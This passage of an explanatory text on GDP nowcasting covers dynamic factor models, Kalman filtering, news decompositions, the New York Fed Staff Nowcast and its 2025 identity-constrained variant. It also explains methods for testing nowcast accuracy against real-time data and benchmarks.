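On 5 December, the last three rows of the realigned dataset would contain these months:

| Row | ISM survey | Retail sales | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | November | October | September |
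| Second-newest | October | September | August |
| Third-newest | September | August | July |

The realigned table has no gaps, so standard methods for extracting factors work on it. In a regression on the indicators themselves, realignment is equivalent to giving each indicator its own cut-off, and does no harm. It matters more when extracting factors, because the calculation treats November's survey and September's trade figure as describing the same month. A shock that hit every series in September would appear in three different rows, so it would be harder to recognise as a common movement.

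Marcellino and Schumacher add that the correlations between realigned series depend on the release calendar. When the trade report arrives on 8 December, the whole trade column shifts by one month relative to the others, which can change the estimated factor for past months too. A forecaster who wants the factor to describe a single calendar month has to keep the series in their original positions and estimate the missing values.

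## Dynamic factor models and updating after each release

A dynamic factor model keeps each observation in the calendar month it refers to and estimates any missing values. It assumes that a few unobserved factors, such as the general pace of activity, drive most of the movement in many indicators. A forecaster can use estimates of these factors to predict any series for any month, including monthly GDP growth, which BEA does not publish.

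The 2008 framework of Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small grew out of a Federal Reserve Board project that began in 2003, according to *Nowcasting with daily data* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2011). The European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the central banks of Ireland, New Zealand and Norway later built their own versions. *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) reviews how the framework has developed since.

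### The model

With a single factor f, the model for indicator i in month m is

xᵢ(m) = μᵢ + λᵢ f(m) + eᵢ(m)

Here μᵢ is the indicator's average and λᵢ is its loading, which measures how strongly it responds to the factor. The last term, eᵢ, is movement peculiar to that series, such as the effect of a strike or a sampling error. The factor follows an autoregression:

f(m) = a f(m−1) + u(m)

Monthly GDP growth g has the same form as any other series:

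g(m) = μ + λ f(m) + e(m)

The model then weights five months of growth by ⅓, ⅔, 1, ⅔ and ⅓ to get the quarterly growth that BEA publishes. It treats the quarterly series as a monthly one with gaps, assigning BEA's figure to the last month of each quarter and leaving the other two months blank.

Bańbura and colleagues stress the autoregression because few series are available for the latest months. The model's estimate for September helps to estimate October. Larger models have several factors, each with its own loadings, and one factor can depend on the past values of another.

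### Unpublished figures as missing data

The Kalman filter is a procedure for estimating something unobserved from noisy and incomplete data. For a nowcast it works as follows:

1. Predict the new month's factor from the previous month's estimate.
2. Use the factor to predict each indicator.
3. Subtract the prediction from each published figure. An indicator with no figure yet gets no subtraction and has no effect.
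4. Move the factor estimate by the difference times a number called the gain. If the loading is 1, the gain is V ÷ (V + N), where V is the variance of the factor estimate before the release and N is the variance of the indicator's own movements.
5. Revise the estimates for earlier months, since November's data also say something about October. This backward pass is known as smoothing.
6. Run the factor equation forward to the end of the quarter and apply the five weights.

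In this small example, a = 0.5 and the monthly shocks to the factor have a variance of 1. A business survey and retail sales, both measured so that 0 is an average month, each equal the factor plus unrelated noise with a variance of 1. Monthly GDP growth is 0.2% plus 0.2 times the factor. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the factor was exactly 0 in August and September. The releases come in the same order as in autumn 2026, but their values are invented.

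| Release | Predicted | Released | Factor: October | November | December | Quarterly growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60% | 0.34 |
| October survey | 0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.77% | 0.27 |
| October retail sales | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.74% | 0.24 |
| November survey | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.80% | 0.19 |

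Before the October survey, V is 1 and the gain is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, so a survey result 1.2 above the prediction raises the factor estimate by 0.6. The survey also reduces V to 0.5, so the gain for retail sales is only 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = ⅓.

The November survey arrives two weeks before November's retail sales, so the filter first updates on the survey alone. The survey raises the estimate for November most, but also raises October's slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. The standard error falls with every release, whether the nowcast rises or falls, because in this simple model the standard error depends only on which figures have been published.

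A dynamic factor model uses the same loadings and autoregression at every forecast horizon. Each new release only fills in a missing value, whereas MIDAS regressions with separate cut-offs need new coefficients for each one. The filter also treats the months before a late-starting series begins as missing values.

This convenience depends on a sound joint model. In a factor model, a bad trade equation distorts the factor and, through it, the predictions for every other series, whereas an error in a bridge equation for trade does not affect the bridge equation for retail sales.

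### Estimating the coefficients

The forecaster observes neither the factor nor the loadings, and doubling the factor while halving the loadings gives the same predictions, so the forecaster has to fix the factor's scale with a normalisation. With several factors, the forecaster often also decides in advance which series can load on which factor.

Giannone, Reichlin and Small estimated their model in two steps. First, they computed principal components, the combinations of series that account for most of their joint variation, and used regressions on these components to estimate the loadings and the autoregression. Second, they used the Kalman filter to handle the ragged edge.

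Bańbura and colleagues instead use maximum likelihood, which finds the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. One way to do this is to start with trial coefficients, use the filter to estimate the factors and missing values, re-estimate the coefficients from the result, and repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

Bayesian estimation alternates between similar steps but draws at random from the plausible values each time. Many rounds produce a distribution of nowcasts, whose spread includes uncertainty about the coefficients. The standard errors in the example exclude this uncertainty because they treat the coefficients as known.

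### The mixed-frequency vector autoregression

A close alternative dispenses with factors. A mixed-frequency vector autoregression (VAR) puts unobserved monthly GDP growth and the monthly indicators into one list, z, and lets each depend on the recent past of all of them:

z(m) = c + A₁z(m−1) + … + Aₚz(m−p) + w(m)

The five weights again link monthly GDP growth to the published quarterly figure, and the Kalman filter fills in missing values. The VAR therefore also works at every offset and predicts each release.

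A dynamic factor model has far fewer coefficients than a large VAR. A VAR with 35 series and four lags has 35 × 35 × 4 = 4,900 coefficients, before constants and variances. Five factors with four lags need only 100 for their dynamics, plus loadings and a few coefficients for each series. Forecasters keep a VAR manageable by using fewer series or by pulling the coefficients towards plausible values, as in GDPNow's Bayesian VARs. Ankargren, Unosson and Yang, for instance, use a steady-state prior, which brings in outside knowledge about each series' long-run average.

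A VAR suits a forecaster who wants to know how a few particular series affect one another, since it does not require a small set of factors to explain their common movements. A factor model is the more natural choice for dozens of overlapping surveys and activity measures. O'Keeffe and Petrova point out a weakness in the usual versions of both models, which do not require the GDP forecast to equal the sum of the forecasts for its components.

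### News and revisions

Because the model predicts every series, a forecaster can trace each change in the nowcast to particular releases. Bańbura and colleagues define news as the difference between a released figure and the model's prediction for it. When nothing else changes,

revision to the nowcast = sum over releases of weight × (released − predicted)

The weight depends on the gain and on how much a change in the factor moves GDP growth. In the example, one extra unit in October's factor also raises the predictions for November and December by 0.5 and 0.25, so quarterly growth rises by 0.2 × (1 + ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.25) ≈ 0.283 points. The weight on October's retail sales is a third of that, or 0.094. Their news was −0.3, so the nowcast fell by about 0.03 points.

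October's retail sales were better than in an average month, but they lowered the nowcast because the survey had already raised the model's sales prediction to 0.6 and the actual figure was 0.3. Similarly, a fall in sales raises the nowcast if the model had predicted a larger fall.

Journalists usually measure the surprise in a release against economists' average forecast, which data providers collect until the day before. If a figure beats that consensus but falls short of the model's prediction, the nowcast falls even though the headline reports a positive surprise.

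News also depends on the order of publication. If retail sales had come out before the survey, their predicted value would have been 0 and they would have raised the nowcast. A forecaster who updates only once, after both releases, measures both against the same earlier prediction.

| Order of release | Attributed to the survey | Attributed to retail sales | Total revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey first | +0.17 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
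| Retail sales first | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Both in one update | +0.11 | +0.03 | +0.14 |

The nowcast ends at 0.74% in all three cases. The data determine the total, but the release calendar and the update schedule affect how much of it goes to each series. A chart of contributions therefore does not show how informative an indicator is in general.

Two other things can move a nowcast. Statistical offices revise old figures, and forecasters re-estimate their coefficients. O’Keeffe and Petrova separate the effects by changing one thing at a time:

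1. Add the new figures, keeping the old history and old coefficients. The change is the effect of news.
2. Replace the old history with the revised one. The change is the effect of data revisions.
3. Re-estimate the coefficients. The remaining change is the effect of re-estimation.

Suppose that after the November survey, the statistical office revises October's retail sales from 0.3 to 0.6. The nowcast rises from 0.80% to 0.82%. If the forecaster then re-estimates GDP's loading at 0.25 instead of 0.2, the nowcast rises again to 0.88%, although no new month of data has arrived.

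### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast

The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021 because the pandemic's extreme figures had made the model hard to estimate. It announced a rebuilt version in September 2023. It still publishes a nowcast, and Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026) includes the one from 23 October 2026.

*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the rebuilt model, which uses 35 series starting in January 1985. All the series load on a global factor. Surveys, labour data, and price or nominal series also have a factor each, and a fifth factor operates only from March to September 2020. The bank re-estimates the coefficients on the first Wednesday of each quarter and updates the nowcast every Friday. Its estimates for a quarter start about a month before the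 quarter begins. Those for 2023:Q1 go back to early December 2022, when publication was still suspended.

The paper prints the five weights with a factor of 1/9 in the main text and 1/3 in the appendix. The two versions put monthly growth on different scales, so mixing them when reproducing the model makes predicted GDP growth wrong by a factor of three.

Three changes were meant to make the model more robust. A slow-moving trend lets average GDP growth drift, as it did when US growth slowed in the early 2000s. The typical size of shocks to the factors and to individual series can vary over time. The model can also treat a very large one-off shock as an outlier.

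In the small example, if retail sales become erratic and the variance of their own movements rises from 1 to 4, the gain falls from 0.33 to 0.11. The same disappointing figure then lowers October's factor by 0.03 instead of 0.1. When many related series differ from their predicted values at the same time, a model with changing volatility instead raises the variance of the common factor, so new data move the nowcast more.

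Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the nowcasts that this model would have produced since 2006. For the second quarter of 2020, its estimate of annualised GDP growth was −16.4% in mid-April, then fell to −143.1% in early May when the April employment figures were added. Annualised growth cannot fall below −100%, because GDP cannot be negative, but a linear model does not impose this limit. After further releases and changes to the outlier estimates, the final nowcast was about −36.5%, compared with BEA's advance estimate of −32.9%.

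The reconstruction also shows what usually moves the nowcast. In 2017–2019, surveys accounted for 21% of its total movement, labour data for 14%, data revisions for 9%, and changes in coefficients and outlier estimates for 6%. This last category covers changes in how the model translates data into a nowcast, rather than the effect of newly published figures. Its share was 19% in 2021–2022, when the nowcast moved more than five times as much per quarter.

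### Adding the accounting identity

O’Keeffe and Petrova, both at the New York Fed, start from this model and take GDP out of it. Their model has 43 series and predicts six components of GDP jointly. It then adds them up:

GDP growth = sum of (share of GDP last quarter × growth) for consumption, investment, government spending, exports and imports + contribution of inventories

The share for imports is negative. Using only last quarter's shares is simpler than BEA's chain-weighting, but O’Keeffe and Petrova find that it gives nearly identical results.

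| | Staff Nowcast (2023) | Version with the identity (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 35 | 43 |
| Factors, besides global and pandemic | Surveys, nominal, labour | Consumption, investment, trade |
| Source of the GDP nowcast | GDP's own loadings | Sum of six components |
| Slow-moving trend | Output growth | Government spending |
| Higher imports than predicted | Raise the nowcast | Lower it |
| Higher import prices than predicted, same import bill | Lower it | Raise it |

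The import rows show the practical difference. The unconstrained model treats imports as a sign of strong demand, while the accounts subtract them from GDP. If import prices turn out higher but the import bill is unchanged, import volume must be lower, so the accounts subtract less.

Like GDPNow, this model builds GDP from its components, but it estimates them all together. It can therefore give a probability band for GDP and a news decomposition for each component and for the total. Surveys have about the same influence as in the unconstrained model. They matter most at the start of the quarter, and their weights fall towards zero as hard data arrive.

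### The first quarter of 2025

The two models usually give similar nowcasts, but in early 2025 they diverged by almost six points. American firms were importing heavily, probably to get ahead of new tariffs, and consumer spending had started the year weakly. O’Keeffe and Petrova list the largest movements in the constrained nowcast:

| Weekly update | Release | Effect on annualised growth |
|---|---|---|
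| 7 February | December exports | −0.53 |
| 7 February | December imports | −0.36 |
| 14 February | January export prices | −0.55 |
| 28 February | January consumption | −1.84 |
| 7 March | January imports | −2.01 |

The consumption effect is large because January is the first month of the quarter and consumption is about 70% of GDP. Through the accounting identity alone, a monthly consumption figure 0.1% below its prediction takes about 4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28 points off annualised growth. A loss of 1.84 points corresponds to spending roughly 0.7% below the prediction. The model removes gold from the trade data, so gold does not explain the import effect.

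investingLive's *NY Fed GDP tracker paints a different picture* (2025) reported that the standard model's estimate rose only slightly on 28 March, from 2.72% to 2.86%. Disappointing consumption data lowered the estimate, but stronger factory orders raised it by more. On the same day, GDPNow's estimate fell from −1.8% to −2.8%.

On 18 April the standard model gave 2.58% and the constrained one −3.16%. Twelve days later, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)* (2025) put growth at −0.3%. Both nowcasts missed by about 2.9 points, in opposite directions. Their average, −0.29%, almost exactly matched that estimate, but one quarter is not enough evidence to justify averaging them.

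The components of GDP explain both misses. Net exports subtracted 4.83 points from growth, according to Higgins, and the standard model has no accounting link that would carry all of that subtraction through to GDP. Its nowcast of 2.58% was meant to predict GDP growth but was a reasonable estimate of domestic momentum instead. It was much closer to the growth of private domestic demand (consumer spending plus private fixed investment), which BEA put at 3.0%.

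The constrained model subtracted imports but included too little of the offsetting rise in inventories, partly because the published monthly data did not include BEA's March adjustment to inventories. Higgins cites an estimate that the adjustment added 1.2 percentage points to GDP growth. If so, a forecaster who knew all the published data in advance would still have predicted growth well below BEA's figure.

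Before the official release, O'Keeffe and Petrova calculated that if stockpiling explained all of the import surprises for December and January, and inventories offset them completely, the nowcast would be −3.16 + 0.36 + 2.01 = −0.79%. This was the closest of the three figures, but it required an assumption about inventories that the model could not supply. The news decomposition made it easy to see how much depended on that assumption. In the standard model, removing the import surprises would have changed the nowcast little.

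Which model came closer depends on the vintage of GDP. By March 2026 the official figure was −0.6%, according to Fox Business' *US economic growth revised lower in fourth quarter*. Measured against that figure, the standard model's error is 3.2 points and the constrained model's is 2.6. The figure may have changed again, because the annual update of September 2026 reopened every quarter from 2021:Q1 to 2026:Q1 to revision, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates to the National, Industry, State, and County*.

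### Objections and replies

Factor models need many assumptions, some plainly false. Bańbura and colleagues call their own daily version "obviously misspecified" because it assumes that each series' own movements are unrelated to those of other series and to their own past, and that errors follow a normal distribution. Citing earlier work by Catherine Doz, Giannone and Reichlin, they argue that maximum likelihood estimates stay reliable despite these faults when there are many series.

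That reply is more convincing for the estimated factors than for the probability bands. In the Staff Nowcast reconstruction, the 68% band for 2020:Q2 was only 2.8 points wide at the end of the quarter, but the final nowcast missed BEA's advance estimate by at least 3.5 points. For the following quarter, the band was 2.7 points wide and the miss was 8.2 points. Two pandemic quarters are weak evidence about ordinary ones, but they show that a model that allows for changing volatility and outliers can still produce bands that are too narrow.

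Another objection is that loadings may not be stable. In the reconstruction, for example, import prices for August and September 2008 were lower than predicted, which helped raise the nowcast for the fourth quarter to 2.7% on 10 October. Cheaper imports may be good news in normal times, but prices that autumn were probably falling because world demand was collapsing. BEA's advance estimate for the quarter was −3.8%.

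Almuzara and colleagues allow volatility and trend growth to change, and they re-estimate the model every quarter. Within each estimation, however, a series has the same loading in 1985 as in 2023. The earlier Staff Nowcast used only the latest 15 years of data, which would let the loadings adapt sooner. Almuzara and colleagues chose a longer sample partly because it includes more recessions. Neither sample length would have helped much in early 2025, when imports rose for a reason with few precedents in the data.

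The accounting identity addresses the criticism that standard factor models link GDP too loosely to its components. It works best for consumption and trade, which have monthly data. O'Keeffe and Petrova's nowcasts of investment and government spending barely improve during the quarter. Although inventories are about 1% of GDP, they are a large source of error, and the identity carries that error directly into the GDP nowcast.

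Even with the identity, setting up the model also requires judgement. O'Keeffe and Petrova compared more than 60 specifications, with different factors, lags, priors and series, over the same 75 quarters for which they report an average accuracy gain of about 15%. Some of that gain could come from the search across specifications. In 2025:Q1, the first quarter after their sample, the comparison was nearly a tie when measured against the advance estimate.

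## How to test a nowcast at each point in the quarter

Testing a nowcasting method means recreating its estimates for past quarters, using only the data available on each forecast date, and comparing them with the official figures. The comparison has to be separate for each point in the quarter, because a method can be accurate with three months of data but no better than a guess with one, and averaging the results would hide that difference.

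### The procedure

1. **Fix the forecast origins.** Choose days or offsets that recur in every quarter, and do so before looking at any errors.
2. **Rebuild the dataset for each origin.** For every month of every series, take the latest value published on or before that date. ALFRED, an archive run by the St. Louis Fed, holds past values of US series with their release dates. The Philadelphia Fed keeps a similar collection, whose monthly vintages follow BEA's advance, second and third GDP estimates, according to *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026).
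3. **Re-estimate the model on that dataset.** The sample can grow with each origin (recursive estimation) or keep a constant length (rolling estimation). Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, also describe a fixed scheme, which estimates the model only once.
4. **Record one error per quarter at each offset.** Store the origin, the latest month of each indicator and the vintage of the official figure with it.
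5. **Report the average error separately for each offset,** using the same quarters throughout.

Forecasts at different horizons should be compared over the same quarters, but this condition is easy to break. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) studied forecasts by the Federal Reserve Board's staff. Its main sample had 79 quarters with forecasts at all six horizons. When quarters that lacked some horizons were added, the errors for consumer price inflation began to violate the rule that later forecasts should be at least as accurate as earlier ones. The extra short-horizon forecasts came from the start of the sample, when inflation was volatile, and the extra long-horizon ones came from the end.

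Pooling errors across offsets causes a similar problem. For GDPNow, a pooled average would give 2026:Q3 about 60% more weight than 2025:Q4, which had fewer updates because of the shutdown.

Starting the test period earlier yields more forecast errors to evaluate but leaves fewer quarters for the first estimation. Clements and Galvão used data starting in 1959 and began testing in 1985, which gave them 77 forecast errors at each horizon.

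### Real-time, pseudo-real-time and final data

A real-time test uses stored vintages of the data. A pseudo-real-time test uses today's dataset but removes the figures that would not yet have been published, given the usual publication lags. A final-data test uses all of today's dataset.

| Test | Months available | Values | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | As on the date | As on the date | Hindsight in the model's design |
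| Pseudo-real-time | By typical lags | Today's | The same, plus revisions and unusual delays |
| Final-data | All | Today's | All of these, plus the ragged edge |

Studies differ in how they use the term "pseudo-real-time". *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) uses it for any test on the latest data vintage, so it is worth checking whether a study with that label applies publication lags.

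Stored vintages already reflect publication delays, but they may not go back far. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025), a euro-area study, has GDP vintages for all 19 countries only from January 2015. A pseudo-real-time test can cover earlier recessions. Comparing its results with those from stored vintages, over the years both tests cover, gives some idea of how much revisions matter for the method.

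Testing a model on revised data can make it look more accurate or less accurate. When Clements and Galvão switched to the latest vintage, the RMSE of their one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts with unemployment as the indicator fell by about 20%, but their growth forecasts became less accurate. They also changed the official figure they compared the forecasts with, so revisions to the indicators may explain only part of either result.

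A method can also have similar average errors on real-time and revised data while relying on different variables in each. Agyekum and Obese found little difference in accuracy between the two when forecasting US inflation, but one of their methods, a random forest, relied heavily on the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) with the revised data and hardly at all with the real-time data.

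That contrast should be treated with caution because the paper also reports revisions of up to 11 percentage points to annual PCE inflation, which are implausibly large and probably come from changes in the index's base year. If an index stands at 110 in one vintage, and a new base year puts the next month at 100 in the next vintage, growth calculated across the two vintages is −9% even if prices barely moved. Errors like this would make the real-time series a poor predictor, so the random forest would make little use of it. Calculating each growth rate within a single vintage avoids the problem.

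Hindsight can affect a test even when the data are strictly real-time. *MACROCAST* (2026), which tests a pretrained forecasting model on monthly vintages, acknowledges that its rules for transforming and excluding series came from a study of revised data. O'Keeffe and Petrova's search across more than 60 specifications raises the same concern.

Nowcasts published before the official figure avoid this bias. They also ensure that a language model used as the forecaster cannot have memorised the figure, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) points out. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, describes the New York Fed's nowcasts as free of it, but that holds only from 2016, because the bank simulated the nowcasts for 2002–2015 afterwards.

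### Choosing the official figure

Sometimes the choice of official figure, which forecasters call the "actual", hardly matters. BEA's three estimates of growth in 2022:Q1 were −1.4%, −1.5% and −1.6%. For 2026:Q3 it matters a great deal. Suppose a rival to GDPNow, whose final nowcast was 3.3%, had predicted 4.0%:

| Error against | Nowcast of 3.3% | Nowcast of 4.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate (3.4%) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
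| Second estimate (4.3%) | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The choice of data vintage used as the actual value can also change how models rank over a whole sample. Clements and Galvão found that MIDAS regressions with two months of data on unemployment claims or new orders beat a quarterly model when the forecasts were compared with the latest vintage, but not when they were compared with the first release.

Measuring errors against the first release keeps later information out of them. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) uses the first release for this reason when evaluating professional forecasters. It is also the figure that financial markets are waiting for. A central bank may care more about what the economy actually did, which favours a later figure. But the latest vintage reflects changes in definitions that no forecaster was trying to predict, and even BEA's own advance estimates missed it by an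 average of 1.21 points in Fixler and colleagues' study.

The latest figures for older quarters have also been through more revisions than those for recent quarters. In December 2026, the figures for 2006 have been through 20 years of revisions, while the figure for 2026:Q3 has been revised only once. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, evaluate forecasts against figures published a fixed time after each target period. A simple way to do this is to use BEA's third estimate for every quarter. Siliverstovs uses the second estimate and repeats the analysis with the advance, third and latest figures, which shows whether the conclusions depend on the choice.

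### Benchmarks for the same date

A nowcast needs a benchmark that forecasters could have computed on the same day. The simplest is the historical mean, the average growth rate in the GDP vintage available that day. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2017) call a forecast useless if the variance of its errors is at least as large as the variance of the target. A nowcast that cannot beat the historical mean is useless by roughly the same standard.

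Like a MIDAS regression, an autoregression uses recent growth, so it lacks its latest input when last quarter's GDP is not out yet. Siliverstovs therefore compares each weekly nowcast with the benchmark forecast available at that point. For 2009:Q3, the benchmark was a two-quarter-ahead forecast for the nowcast of 29 May and a one-quarter-ahead forecast for the nowcast of 4 September.

It is best to compare a nowcast with both an autoregression and the historical mean. In Siliverstovs's comparison, the autoregression had the lower mean squared error over the whole sample, but during expansions its error was up to 20% higher than the historical mean's.

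A survey consensus is usually a harder test, because professional forecasters can use the same monthly data as well as their own judgement. The fair comparison is with the model's nowcast from the survey date. The Survey of Professional Forecasters comes out once a quarter, so a nowcast from the end of the quarter uses weeks of data that the forecasters didn't have.

Some benchmarks are too easy to beat. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) compares survey nowcasts of US nominal GDP with a forecast of no growth. Up to 2019, the survey's RMSE was 0.22 times the benchmark's, but this shows little skill because nominal GDP rises in almost every quarter.

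### Testing whether a difference could be chance

The usual test of equal accuracy comes from the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. For each quarter, let d be the benchmark's squared error minus the nowcast's. If d is unrelated from quarter to quarter, the statistic for n quarters is

t = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √n)

A value far from zero suggests that the difference is not due to chance alone. If neighbouring quarters are correlated, the standard error has to account for it, and short samples need a further correction.

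The test works less well when the nowcasting model contains its benchmark. For example, an autoregression with retail sales added becomes the plain autoregression if the coefficient on sales is zero, so the plain version is "nested" in the larger one. If sales do not improve the forecast, their estimated coefficient will still differ from zero by chance, which adds noise to the larger model's forecasts. This raises its expected squared error above the benchmark's, so the test is biased against the larger model, and the test statistic does not follow the normal distribution.

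Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out the correct distribution of the test statistic in a series of papers from 2001. It depends on the number of extra variables, the length of the test period relative to the estimation period, and whether estimation is recursive or rolling. In more complicated cases they use a bootstrap, which simulates many histories in which the extra variables have no effect and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the value from the actual data. Clements and Galvão applied this method to their MIDAS regressions.

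Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, offer a shortcut. They subtract an estimate of the noise from the larger model's squared error. With the smaller model as 1 and the larger as 2, the adjusted difference for each quarter is

c = (error 1)² − [(error 2)² − (forecast 1 − forecast 2)²]

The forecaster divides the average of c by its standard error. If the result exceeds 1.645, the forecaster concludes at the 5% level that the larger model helps. The threshold at the 10% level is 1.282. In simulations where the extra variables were useless, the 10% test wrongly favoured the larger model about 8% of the time. The unadjusted test did so less than 1% of the time, so it would also tend to miss indicators that do help.

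However, the adjustment changes what the test measures. Suppose growth is 2.0%, the small model predicts 1.5% and the large one 2.6%. The large model has the bigger error, but c = 0.25 − (0.36 − 1.21) = 1.10, which counts in its favour because its forecast moved in the right direction, though too far. Clark and McCracken explain in their 2011 survey that such a test checks whether the larger model would be better with unlimited data for estimating its coefficients. Someone choosing a model for next quarter should also look at the unadjusted errors.

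Data revisions complicate the tests further. If they partly correct measurement errors in a predictable way, uncertainty about the coefficients can affect the test result even when the models are not nested. Clark and McCracken (2007) derive corrected standard errors for that case.

Errors at successive offsets for one quarter are not independent. Siliverstovs has 21 weekly nowcasts for each of 74 quarters, which gives 1,554 errors but only 74 outcomes for GDP growth. If a nowcaster uses all information well, the correlation between an early and a late error equals the late RMSE divided by the early one. In the earlier example, where an indicator captures half the variance of monthly GDP growth, this correlation is about 0.9 between k = 1 and k = 2. A model may therefore beat its benchmark at 15 of 21 dates because of the same few quarters each time.

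### Errors should not grow as data arrive

Patton and Timmermann set out a useful check. For a given quarter, the expected squared error of an ideal nowcast cannot rise as information accumulates:

expected (late error)² ≤ expected (early error)²

A nowcast that makes good use of its data should not become less accurate on average as new data arrive, because the forecaster can always ignore them and repeat the old estimate. This holds even if the economy becomes more volatile over time, provided that the early and late errors are for the same quarters.

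A sample can break the rule even when the method is sound. With a few dozen quarters, chance alone can make the errors at k = 2 larger than those at k = 1. The rule also ignores uncertainty in the estimated coefficients, which can matter if the equation for a later offset has more coefficients.

Other violations point to a real fault. Suppose growth depends slightly on the previous quarter (with a coefficient of 0.1) and strongly on the one before that (0.8). A regression on the previous quarter alone leaves 75% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% for a regression on the older quarter alone. A forecaster who replaces the older figure with the newer one therefore makes the forecast worse. This mistake can occur when each offset has its own equation. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023), which extends the check to quantile forecasts, also mentions models that leave out relevant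 variables at short horizons.

Falling errors are weak evidence that a nowcast is good. In Patton and Timmermann's simulations, the check on squared errors rarely detected forecasts with equal amounts of added noise at every horizon. Another check detected them about 70–99% of the time. It requires that

average (revision²) ≤ 2 × average (revision × actual growth)

Revisions that mostly add noise violate this, because they are large but unrelated to the outcome.

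Fosten and Gutknecht (2020) developed a formal test of whether nowcasts improve as data arrive in *Testing Nowcast Monotonicity with Estimated Factors*. The test also works for bridge equations. In related work, they provide a method for finding when in the quarter a factor model starts to beat its benchmark.

### How one crisis quarter can decide the result

Suppose a method's nowcasts miss by 0.5 points in each of four ordinary quarters, whether they are made early or late in the quarter. In a fifth quarter, during a crisis, the early nowcast misses by 6 points and the late one by 2 points.

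| | Early nowcast | Late nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all five quarters | √[(4 × 0.25 + 36) ÷ 5] = 2.72 | √[(4 × 0.25 + 4) ÷ 5] = 1.00 |
| MAE, all five quarters | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| RMSE without the crisis | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The additional data reduced the RMSE by 63% but made no difference in four of the five quarters. In the test of equal accuracy, the differences in squared errors are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 32, so t is exactly 1, well short of significance. It would still be 1 if the early nowcast's error in the crisis quarter were 60 points, because one quarter is not enough to establish a regular pattern.

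Over 2002–2019, the New York Fed model's mean squared error twenty weeks before the release was 16.5% higher than that of the historical mean. Adding the first two quarters of 2020, when the pandemic began, made it 5.4% lower than the historical mean's. The model's errors had fallen steadily as the release approached, but with these quarters included, the most accurate nowcasts were those made 7–12 weeks before the release, because the estimates for 2020:Q2 came close to the actual figure in those weeks and then moved away.

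Relative and absolute accuracy can change in opposite directions. In the comparison of survey nowcasts with a forecast of zero growth, adding three quarters of 2020 lowered the ratio of the RMSEs from 0.22 to 0.16, although both RMSEs rose.

Some studies, such as *MACROCAST*, leave out the pandemic period. This gives a clearer picture of ordinary quarters but discards those when a timely estimate was most valuable. It is better to report results both with and without 2020, along with a running total of the differences in squared errors between two methods. If the total rises or falls steadily, one method is regularly more accurate. If it jumps suddenly, the ranking depends on a single quarter. *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (2025) plots these totals separately for five cut-off dates, from 28 days before the end of the target period to its last day.

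Even if a study excludes 2020 from its average error, a model estimated recursively in 2022 still uses the pandemic quarters, which can distort the coefficients used in later nowcasts. The study should state how it treats 2020 in both estimation and evaluation.

### Testing probability ranges

A forecaster who publishes an 80% range expects it to contain the actual figure in about 80% of quarters. The first test is whether it does, again separately for each offset. The result is imprecise in small samples. With 40 independent quarters, a correct 80% range can easily contain the actual figure in anywhere from 68% to 92% of them.

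Coverage alone would reward ranges that are too wide in calm times and too narrow in crises, as long as the average came out right. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, therefore also use the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range,

score = width + 10 × distance by which the actual figure falls outside

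For 2026:Q3, a range of 2% to 4% would score 2 against the advance estimate of 3.4%, and a range of 1% to 5% would score 4. Against the second estimate of 4.3%, the narrow range would score 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5, and the wide one would still score 4. The choice of official figure can therefore also reverse the ranking of the two ranges.

Becker and colleagues build their ranges from quantiles of the sizes of past forecast errors, because a few extreme errors dominate methods based on squared errors. If the range for a longer horizon is narrower than the range for a shorter one, they average the two. In the crisis example, four of the five early errors are 0.5, so the 80% range is the nowcast plus or minus 0.5 points, while the RMSE is 2.72. The quantile describes ordinary quarters well, but a reader couldn't tell from that range that the method had once missed by 6 points.

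## How accuracy changes as data are released

Nowcast errors usually shrink as a quarter's data come in, but in most tests by only about 25% or less, far short of the theoretical benchmark. The gain depends on the indicator, the years tested and whether the previous quarter's GDP is released during that time. The table lists the most relevant tests. In each, forecasters applied a single method at several points in the quarter.

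| Test | Country and quarters | Data | Forecast origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Galvão, coincident indicators | US, 1985–2004 (77 forecasts per horizon) | Real-time | k = 0, 1, 2 |
| Clements and Galvão, leading indicators | US, 1989–2002 (51 forecasts per horizon) | Real-time GDP, revised indicators | k = 0, 1, 2 |
| Andreou and colleagues | US, 2006–2008 and 2001–2008 | Pseudo-real-time | End of the previous quarter, and two months later |
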